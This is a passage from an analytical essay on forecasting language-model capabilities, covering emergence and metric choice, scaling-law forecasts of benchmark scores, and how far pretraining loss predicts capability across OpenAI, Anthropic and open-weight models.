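Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the right answer, also began to improve only below the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. It started to fall earlier, but they argue that this early fall reflected no knowledge. On a four-option test, a model that is always certain of option A scores 1.5 and a model that gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything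 about the questions. They therefore count only scores below 0.75 as progress, and by that standard the threshold remained.

The same point weakens a 2023 result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that LaMDA's jumps on several BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that, after allowing for the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model beat blind guessing on those tasks.

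So all-or-nothing scoring does not explain the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. Du and colleagues did not try continuous metrics on the two mathematics tests, where p^k is a more likely explanation because a model must get through several steps to reach one answer. Once past the threshold, at losses below 2.2, scores climbed gradually rather than steeply. Since models of all three sizes rose above chance at about the same loss, someone who had seen the smallest one cross the threshold could have predicted roughly when the largest would. It is harder to predict when the first model will cross, because a flat stretch of scores gives no sign of where it ends.

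The loss on the right answer might give early warning of a gain, since it falls before accuracy rises. Du and colleagues reply that the loss on wrong answers can fall at the same time, and that a model only does better on a multiple-choice test when the two losses diverge. A 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues supports them, finding that forecasting scores on these tests requires predicting the loss on wrong answers too. The study also found that using the Brier score did not restore the link between performance and compute.

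Berti and colleagues object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted their larger arithmetic tests on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent looks undramatic. Their example of a sudden gain in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a metric that gives partial credit, is less convincing, because the 2023 paper had already shown that BLEU can change sharply when the error rate changes slightly.

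### When partial credit is worthless

Even if the p^k argument is correct, it may not be very reassuring. Hu and colleagues say that exact match is what evaluators care about, and that a smoother substitute does not explain why exact match suddenly rises. This applies with some force to dangerous skills, many of which are sequences in which one failure ruins the rest. An attack that gets 19 of its 20 steps right may still fail to get into the computer. The threshold in the outsider's example counts successful attacks, so the steep metric is the relevant one.

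If an attack has 20 independent steps, a model needs to get each step right 96.6 percent of the time to succeed in half its attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 98 percent it succeeds 67 percent of the time. An outsider predicting the success rate therefore has to know each step's reliability to within a percentage point or two. They also have to know the number of steps, because at 96.6 percent per step a 40-step attack works only a quarter of the time.

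This shows that steepness matters in practice, but the formula still gives the crossing point if step reliability improves regularly and the number of steps is known. Long sequences also don't explain accelerated emergence. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows their law at its own speed, the success rate of the whole sequence improves more and more slowly relative to that law, because the slowest-improving step limits it.

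A task is all-or-nothing only if the model can't repair its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 20-step attack 12 percent of the time. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, reliability per step rises to 99 percent and overall success to 82 percent. Even without that ability, ten independent attempts at the whole attack give it a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A model attacking software can often run its exploit and see whether it worked. Training a model to check its own work could therefore lower the crossing point a great deal without making the model better at any single step. Hu and colleagues tested film titles, dates and short programs, and it is still an open question how closely real attacks follow p^k.

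### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence does not fully support either view. Berti and colleagues' survey describes an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, which found no sharp transition with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. The curves were still hard to extrapolate because they were often wavy, and the largest models' scores declined on three of the harder tests. A leaderboard also mixes models from many developers, so the average could look smooth even if each model family improved abruptly at a different size.

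Gu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. The amount the models learned from the biographies changed sharply both as model size grew and as the share of biographies grew. This is evidence that some transitions are real, because the changes appeared in the loss, which is continuous.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, near the scale of a breakthrough, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into a group that fails and a group that succeeds. They still saw two groups when they used a continuous metric. The probability that a run succeeds rises smoothly with scale, but a researcher who trains one model at each size may see a sudden jump. If dangerous skills behave this way, then near the breakthrough scale, someone who knew a rival's compute and efficiency exactly could still predict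 only the probability that its model has the skill.

Krakauer and colleagues (2025) argue that no curve of scores, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent, because showing that requires finding a new mechanism inside the model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, regards the debates over metrics and loss thresholds as a distraction from the internal dynamics of neural networks, which he compares to other complex natural systems. Both arguments concern what should count as emergent, and an outsider could accept either without learning where any crossing point lies.

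*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a measurement problem. It measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution, on the reasoning that a model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the preceding text. Compared with existing methods, this roughly halved the error in extrapolating accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute. The outsider cannot test the rival's model this way, but it could test its own models or open ones to estimate a crossing point before any of them reached it. For a crossing point of 10^28 FLOP, an 18-fold extrapolation would require models with an effective compute of about 6×10^26 FLOP, close to the largest runs of 2026.

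## How well test scores have been forecast from smaller models

An 18-fold extrapolation is short compared with the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted part of GPT-4's programming ability before training had finished, from models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. Researchers have since published forecasts for other models and tests. The errors in these forecasts give an outsider some idea of how far to trust a crossing point estimated in the same way.

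### GPT-4, Llama 3 and OLMo 2

OpenAI predicted results on HumanEval, which asks a model to write short Python programs. A problem's pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. The fitted formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(-k)

where C is training compute and α and k are fitted constants. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI needed problems that even the small models solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI gave no error in percentage points.

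The formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rates, not the share of problems a model solves. Two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 percent have an average pass rate of 50 percent, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 30 percent. The average can also improve while performance on a single problem gets worse, which OpenAI noted sometimes happens with scale. On Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have badly underestimated GPT-4's score.

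*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the test accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. Meta first trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and related their compute to task loss, the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer. It then fitted an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low for a model with 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. But Meta also fitted this curve to older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs, so it already had data on some of the curve's upper part. It showed the result for only one test, the science questions of ARC Challenge.

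Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, published a fuller record of the two-stage method. They forecast two models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of 16 small models that shared the targets' architecture and data. The targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder. The two stages were

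task loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(-k·(task loss − L₀))) + b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test.

On four of eight multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, the forecasts for both models were within 2 points of the true score. The average error over all eight was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC Challenge, the test on which Meta had done well, at about 17 percent below or above the true score. Bhagia and colleagues had excluded two popular tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their results were noisier. They found that when the loss on a test fluctuated a lot between the last saved copies of the largest ladder model, predictions of accuracy from loss tended to be inaccurate for the bigger models. The errors grew when they used the same ladder to forecast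 a model with 32 billion parameters, which took about 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

### Fitting scores directly to compute

Krajewski and colleagues leave out task loss altogether. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they propose

−log Q = A·C^(-α)

where Q is accuracy, and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, which turns 40 percent on a four-option test into 20 percent.

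Suppose that a family of models scores 20 percent at 10^21 FLOP and 35 percent at 10^22. The values of −log Q are 1.61 and 1.05, so ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by about 0.65. The law then predicts a score of 50 percent at 10^23 FLOP and 64 percent at 10^24. If the second measurement had been 33 percent instead of 35, the predicted compute for a score of 50 percent would have nearly doubled, from 9.4×10^22 to 1.8×10^23. (Fitting the law to many runs, as the researchers did, reduces this kind of noise.)

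Researchers in one study trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. They fitted a scaling law to runs between 3×10^18 and 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 points. It was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, 1.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 5.6 on the word problems of GSM8K. A small error in points can still be large relative to the score. For example, the error on LBPP, another programming test, was 1.5 points, or 13 percent of what the models scored.

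In a direct comparison on the same runs, this law missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to errors compounding across the two stages. For example, if accuracy rises by 2.5 points for each 0.01 fall in task loss, a first-stage loss prediction that is 0.02 too high will make the predicted accuracy 5 points too low, before counting any error in the second curve. A good fit to the small models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. On ARC Challenge, one two-stage version fitted the small models better than a more flexible direct formula did, but extrapolated worse.

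When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from parameters and tokens in one step, their average error rose above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a one-step formula with the same inputs, but missed by only 1.8 points on held-out runs. So the number of stages probably matters less than the choice of formula, which forecasters have to make from small-model results before they have seen the larger model.

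The direct law also works when a model can retry a task, as an attacker usually can. Krajewski and colleagues extended it to predict how often a model solves a HumanEval problem at least once in a given number of tries, with an average error of 2.8 points outside the range they had fitted.

For the 12 forecasts, however, they used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only beyond some amount of compute, which differs from test to test. They also did not work out how wide the margin of error on their predictions should be. Developers can use the law to predict how fast an existing skill will improve, but it is little help in predicting a skill that the small models lack.

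### Tests without a regular trend

Researchers who publish a forecasting method try it on tests where they expect a trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how common such trends are across 46 tests from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of the tests (39 percent) had scores that closely followed a straight line once the pretraining loss was transformed with an exponential. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, fluctuated wildly, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

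The 61 percent figure is not a failure rate for forecasts, because Lourie and colleagues classified the shapes of curves and did not predict the scores of larger models. They also counted sudden rises as irregular, though an S-shaped curve like the one used for OLMo 2 might fit some of them. They say better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

Their comparison of two sets of experiments is harder to dismiss. Both sets included models trained on the same collections of text and tested on the same subjects, but they differed in details such as architecture, question format and number of answer options. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ scores showed a trend in the first set but not in the second, apparently because the second set's models covered too narrow a range of losses. So an outsider who finds a clean curve for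 one test format cannot assume that a slightly different format will give the same curve.

The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner, but the order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Knowing that a rival reaches a low loss efficiently is therefore of limited use without knowing which text the loss was measured on.

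### How wrong answers spoil a forecast

In their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, Schaeffer and colleagues also went through the calculation of a score step by step to find where its link with compute weakens.

Scoring a multiple-choice test begins with the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer, out of all the text it could produce. This usually rises steadily with compute. Converting it to an ordinary probability leaves the order of the models unchanged. The examiner then divides the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options. The model gets one point if the right answer has the highest probability of these options and none otherwise. The result becomes harder to predict from the division onward, because it then also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

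The table gives invented probabilities for one question with four options, A to D, where A is right. It covers a small model and two possible versions of a larger one.

| Model | A (right) | B | C | D | Share of A among the options | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Large, first version | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Large, second version | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 |

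In both large versions, the right answer, A, is five times as probable as it was in the small model, and a forecaster could have predicted this increase perfectly. But the first version gets the question right and the second gets it wrong, because the second puts most of the remaining probability on B. Knowing that A has a 40 percent share isn't enough to predict the result either, because the forecaster also has to know the probability of the most likely wrong answer.

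The probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers on a multiple-choice question are much harder to predict from compute than the probability it gives to the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the two tend to rise together as models grow, perhaps because a better model recognises all the options as plausible replies. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Adding more questions does not necessarily fix this. If A is the right answer, moving probability from B to C changes the score only if B or C was close to A in probability, so these shifts do not cancel out as ordinary measurement errors do. The average probability of wrong answers across a test is also a poor guide to the most probable wrong answer on each question.

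Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores to within about 1 percent of their true values using only the loss on right answers. When they tried a loss that also takes wrong answers into account, forecasts improved on some tests, but the error on MMLU rose to about 20 percent. The first method probably worked because its S-shaped curve indirectly accounted for the probabilities that models usually give wrong answers, which may stay fairly regular when every model has the same data and architecture. If so, a curve fitted to one developer's models could give wrong forecasts for another's, even if an outside forecaster knew exactly how probable the right answers were.

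This problem mostly affects multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, because open-ended tests, such as breaking into a computer, have no list of wrong answers. The problem with open-ended tests is that small models often score close to zero.

### Getting a signal from models that fail

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how close in compute the smaller models must be to the target model for forecasts to be reliable. They predicted how often a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 2×10^22 FLOP would solve GSM8K problems, first from very small models and then from progressively larger ones. The forecasts became reliable only once they included models with about a hundredth of the target's compute. When they instead predicted success from the probability that a model assigns to a worked solution,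 the fitted constants stayed stable even with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts of the final score were about as accurate as before.

Forecasts can fail even when the target model used only ten times as much training compute as the largest model used to make the forecast. Delphi is a series of openly available models built for scaling experiments, and its largest member, trained with 10^23 FLOP, solves 25.9 percent of GSM8K problems. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary curve fitted to Delphi models with up to 10^22 FLOP predicted a score 12 points too low. Those smaller models solved almost no problems, so there was little trend to extrapolate.

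Their remedy is to make the test easier by an adjustable amount. One kind of hint shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some of the words masked. With half of the words visible, Delphi models with as little as 9×10^18 FLOP scored above 7 percent. The researchers then fitted one formula to all the models and all the hint levels. Without the terms that set its floor and ceiling, it is

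accuracy = σ(β₁·log C + β₂·H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help, σ is an S-shaped function, and the β values are fitted constants. In this formula, more help has the same effect as more compute. The small models show how accuracy responds to each, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model without help.

The best version used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each word. It was fitted to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, and its forecast was within 3 points of the true score. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This comparison favours hints, because van Adrichem and colleagues left out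 cases where every model already scored above zero.

An outsider could try this method on documented attacks. It would need a worked solution for every task, and nobody knows whether a hint partway through a long attack works like one in a mathematics problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest long agentic tasks as a future application.

Patel and colleagues get an early signal in a related way, by scoring how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. They tested an 18-fold extrapolation within a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, fitting curves to copies saved in the first 80,000 steps and comparing the forecasts with the final copy's scores at 1.4 million steps. The typical error on ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. Their method's error was only 0.3 points on HellaSwag, where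 the other methods missed by about 10, but it was 6.9 points on OpenBookQA, where the compute curve was almost exact.

A full forecast also requires predicting the expert-solution score. Patel and colleagues extrapolated it separately, over a roughly fourfold increase in compute, and were off by about 3 percent of the range the score had covered during training. They chose the score from 80 candidates by checking which one extrapolated best within the early part of the run, and no candidate was best everywhere. They have not shown that the method can forecast large models from small ones, or that it works on agentic tasks.

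### One skill in somebody else's model

Test scores are easiest to forecast when a developer is predicting its own next model. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), researchers used their own recipe to train a model with 8 times the compute of the largest of their smaller runs. Its score on CORE, which combines many tests, fell on the curve they had predicted.

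The table compares this forecast with the others. The second column gives the target model's compute as a multiple of the compute used for the largest model in the fit.

| Forecast | Compute multiple | What it predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 6.7 | 12 tests | 2.0 points on average |
| *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* | 8 | one combined score | on the predicted curve |
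| van Adrichem and colleagues, ordinary curve | 10 | GSM8K | 12 points |
| Patel and colleagues | 18, within one run | 10 tests | 2.4 points, typically |
| Bhagia and colleagues | 80 and 200 | 8 tests | about 4 points on average |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | 1,000 | GSM8K | under 3 points |
| OpenAI | at least 1,000 | groups of HumanEval problems | small, no figure given |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 3,800 (first stage) | ARC Challenge | slightly too low |

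These errors seem to depend more on whether the small models already showed measurable progress on the test than on the distance of the extrapolation. A tenfold extrapolation missed by 12 points, while a 200-fold one missed by about 4. If a dangerous skill has only just appeared, the small models may not have shown measurable progress on tests of it.

Several of these forecasts are more accurate because they predict an average of test scores. If a forecaster's errors on 16 tests are independent and typically 8 points each, the error of the average is only about 2 points. The outsider wants to predict one skill, so the typical error stays at 8 points. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the tests share, such as those from a wrong estimate of compute.

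The outsider also lacks models built to the rival's recipe. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects forecasts. It fitted ordinary S-shaped curves that predict accuracy from loss on 66 tests, then applied them to new training runs. Errors were about four times larger on model families with different data, sizes and architectures than on repeat runs of familiar models. The curves used each new model's true loss, so knowing loss efficiency perfectly would not have prevented the larger errors.

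They did better with a neural network that learned from many past runs how accuracy tends to develop. Across all their comparisons, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the ordinary curves, and its advantage was largest on unfamiliar families. But the network needed test scores from the first fifth of each new run, which a rival is unlikely to share.

The one advantage an outsider may keep is having to extrapolate only a short distance. If it can test models with an effective compute of 6×10^26 FLOP, the rival's 3×10^27 is only five times as much. If its best models stop at 10^25, the gap is 300-fold. In their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that loss curves extrapolated well over a factor of ten. Beyond that, separate fits to the same kind of data, each based on 128 runs, diverged even though they had agreed closely near the data.

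These errors in the forecast scores also misplace the crossing point. On the invented curve used earlier for the direct law, scores near 50 percent rise by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so an error of 2 points misplaces the crossing point by a factor of about 1.4, 4 points by 1.9, and 13 points by 7.5. None of the forecasts in the table concerned a cyberattack test, so the outsider can only guess which factor is closest to its own case.

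## How far pretraining loss determines what a model can do

Several of these forecasts first predicted a loss and then predicted a test score from it. If loss determined what a model can do, the outsider could do the second step just by looking up what other models with the rival's predicted loss have done. The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 make it possible to check whether this works for the leading models.

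### Equal loss, same data

The thesis is that two models with the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, regardless of their size or how long they were trained. Pachocki offers some support for it by relating prediction to compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token to which it assigns probability p needs only −log₂ p bits of storage. An ideal scheme would store a million tokens of OpenAI's test code in about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's loss of 0.91, and in 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76. A model can only save those 27 kilobytes by learning regularities in the code that GPT-4 did not, such as what a function is for or which error a programmer is about to handle. In Pachocki's view, most other techniques in AI make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor.

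Pretraining loss predicts what a model can do fairly well among models trained on the same text. For example, Du and colleagues trained three models spanning a 20-fold range of sizes, and all three rose above chance on MMLU at about the same loss. Meta's OPT models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and those at the same perplexity were making most of their progress on similar tokens, regardless of size.

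*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size and training settings had little effect, as did replacing a transformer, the usual design for language models, with the quite different Mamba.

That result supports the thesis only for models trained on the same data. Loss is an average, so models trained on different data can have the same loss but different skills. Suppose a test set is half prose and half code. A model trained mostly on prose might have a loss of 2.0 on the prose and 1.0 on the code, and one trained mostly on code might have 2.3 and 0.7. Both average 1.5, but only the second is much good at programming. If both had been trained on the same data, an average of 1.5 would have implied roughly the same pair of losses for each, and their skills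 would probably have matched too.

The average loss is even less informative because common strings account for most of it, so a model with an ordinary loss can still have a large gap in some specialist field.

So equal loss is decent evidence of equal capability within one developer's series of models, as long as the developer keeps its data fixed. But the outsider is comparing the rival with other developers, who use different data. The thesis also concerns models before post-training, whereas a rival would attack computers with a post-trained model.

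### OpenAI's scale of losses and skills

Pachocki published the losses and also said what OpenAI's models could do at each level. The table lists these statements, some of them as summarised by overfeed.news. It also shows the probability that a model at each loss typically gives to the correct next token (*e* to the power of minus the loss).

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token | Model or skill |
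|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | transformative cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further transformative capabilities (expected) |

OpenAI filled in the third row after it had built the models and seen what they did, so the row does not show that an outsider worried about cyberattacks could have predicted the crossing point, expressed as a loss, in advance. Nothing in the second column suggests that a rise from 40 to 45 percent should bring transformative skill at breaking into computers, or that another two points should bring new mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection on the day of publication. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would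 fall where on the scale.

The objection is hard to answer. Someone in 2023 who knew the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have extended the curve and said that a model would one day reach 0.76. But they couldn't have said what that model would be able to do without a separate theory of which skills require which loss, and nobody had one. The last row has the same problem. It gives a range of losses but no skill, so almost any impressive result from a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm it.

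A mapping read off afterwards still has some use. If a model with a loss of 0.79 has a skill, then that loss is low enough for the skill, at least with OpenAI's data and methods. The crossing point may well be at a higher loss, anywhere between that model's loss and the loss of the last model that lacked the skill. OpenAI published figures for only 13 models over about four years, so these gaps can be wide.

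The outsider would also struggle to place the rival on OpenAI's scale, because losses measured on different test sets are not comparable. In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Kaplan published Anthropic's losses too, but Anthropic measured them on its own code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, Kaplan says that only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

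### The sudden fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's losses by fitting two connected straight lines to the losses by release date. Loss falls by 0.022 a year until the lines meet in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

The change of slope greatly affects dates predicted from the scale. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

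The old rate is an average over an uneven period, though. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a loss 0.08 lower than that of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. That is a larger drop than the first line predicts for three years. Loss then hardly moved for a long time, except with GPT-4.5, an exception Mowshowitz attributes to the model's larger size. So it is unclear whether 2026 is the start of a lasting faster pace or another large step.

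In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum commenter gw argues for the second reading. gw says people in the field widely knew that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research arriving at once. On gw's account, OpenAI could then apply that research to computing power it already had, in a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certainly right, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and complains that METR's analysis left it out.

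The loss falls by about 0.12 over nine months on the steeper line and by 0.04 over two years on the shallower one. Releasing a two-year backlog of progress at the old rate would therefore explain about a third of the steeper fall. This explanation is compatible with the figures only if the rest came from larger training runs, or from research that was going faster than the stalled models suggested.

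OpenAI did not say how much compute each model took, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from compute and how much from efficiency. The date a loss was reached matters little to an outsider who knows a rival's compute and efficiency. It matters more that a developer's efficiency can improve this abruptly, because an outsider relying on last year's efficiency figure for OpenAI could have predicted a loss that was far too high.

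There are also doubts about whether the curve measures what it seems to. For one, Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for switching to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. If the new tokens were 5 percent longer on OpenAI's code, for example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.861 on the old tokenizer. Loss would then have fallen by 0.05 since GPT-4 instead of staying level, and the curve would look less flat before 2026.

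Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out test set is small. Since every model took the same test, a few unusually hard files would raise all the losses together and leave the trend mostly unchanged. The trend would be less reliable if the files happened to suit the newer models, which is more likely with a small set.

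### Same loss, different capability

These doubts don't affect the strongest evidence against the thesis, which comes from models with almost the same loss. Kaplan's reply pairs the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index, which uses Epoch AI's code but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Scores on this version are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. The table gives Kaplan's figures, as oaoage reports them, next to the public scores.

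| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The public index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which gives some idea of how much 20 points are worth.)

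GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on Anthropic's index. Someone who knew only their losses would have expected them to perform about the same. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to write out a long chain of thought before answering, and these reasoning models score far better as a result. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI itself says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

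Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3 is a sharper test, because ranking them by loss gives the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has clearly lower loss, yet it scores 12 points less than o3 on Anthropic's index and 9 less on the public one. Chance in the benchmarks is unlikely to explain this, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4.5 ends at 139.4 and o3's starts at 145.3.

Loss predicts capability better when post-training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of thought, and the one with the lower loss scores about 10 points higher. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The newest models fit that description. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 whose loss fell steeply and whose index score was well above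 that of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. The new model may also have had better post-training, so its loss may not explain the whole jump.

Over longer periods, the capability gap between models with equal loss becomes very large. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, yet their public index scores were 126 and 153. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, and they scored 138 and 159. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. If OpenAI failed to correct for its new tokenizer, GPT-5.2's base model was somewhat better than its loss suggests, and pretraining accounts for more of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This problem does not affect Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, since all three came after the tokenizer change.

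In 2026, the losses of OpenAI's models also broke from their trend while two capability indices, the ECI and the MCI, did not. To explain this, researchers at METR suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts each token when all the preceding text is already correct. On a real task, the model may write thousands of tokens and has to build on its own earlier ones. A model could therefore become much better at predicting individual tokens without improving as much on long tasks.

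METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports. The mismatch that the hypothesis is meant to explain may also be shrinking. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have gained a steady 14 points a year on the index since September 2024. But the record score rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 174 in November, about twice that pace. One exceptional model could explain this, or the index may be starting to follow the loss after a delay.

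### How much capability rises at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples show that capability can rise without a fall in loss, but he may have picked them for their contrast. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the effect across a group of models. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that he could measure the loss of their base models himself.

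The sample was every open-weight reasoning model with a public ECI score and an available base model, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. That left 19 models, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to them, which one can write as

ECI = a − b·L + c·t

where L is the loss of the base model, adjusted so that the choice of tokenizer makes no difference, t is the release date of the finished model in years, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The one of interest is c. It is the average difference in score between two models with equally good base models that came out a year apart.

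Ivanov estimates that c, the yearly gain in capability at a fixed loss, is 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52 percent as large, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. Falling losses would account for roughly the other half.

Epoch AI's figures point in a similar direction. Its figure of 14 points a year is for reasoning models, and the pace was 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. This comparison is looser because the models without reasoning training also received some post-training and mostly date from an earlier period.

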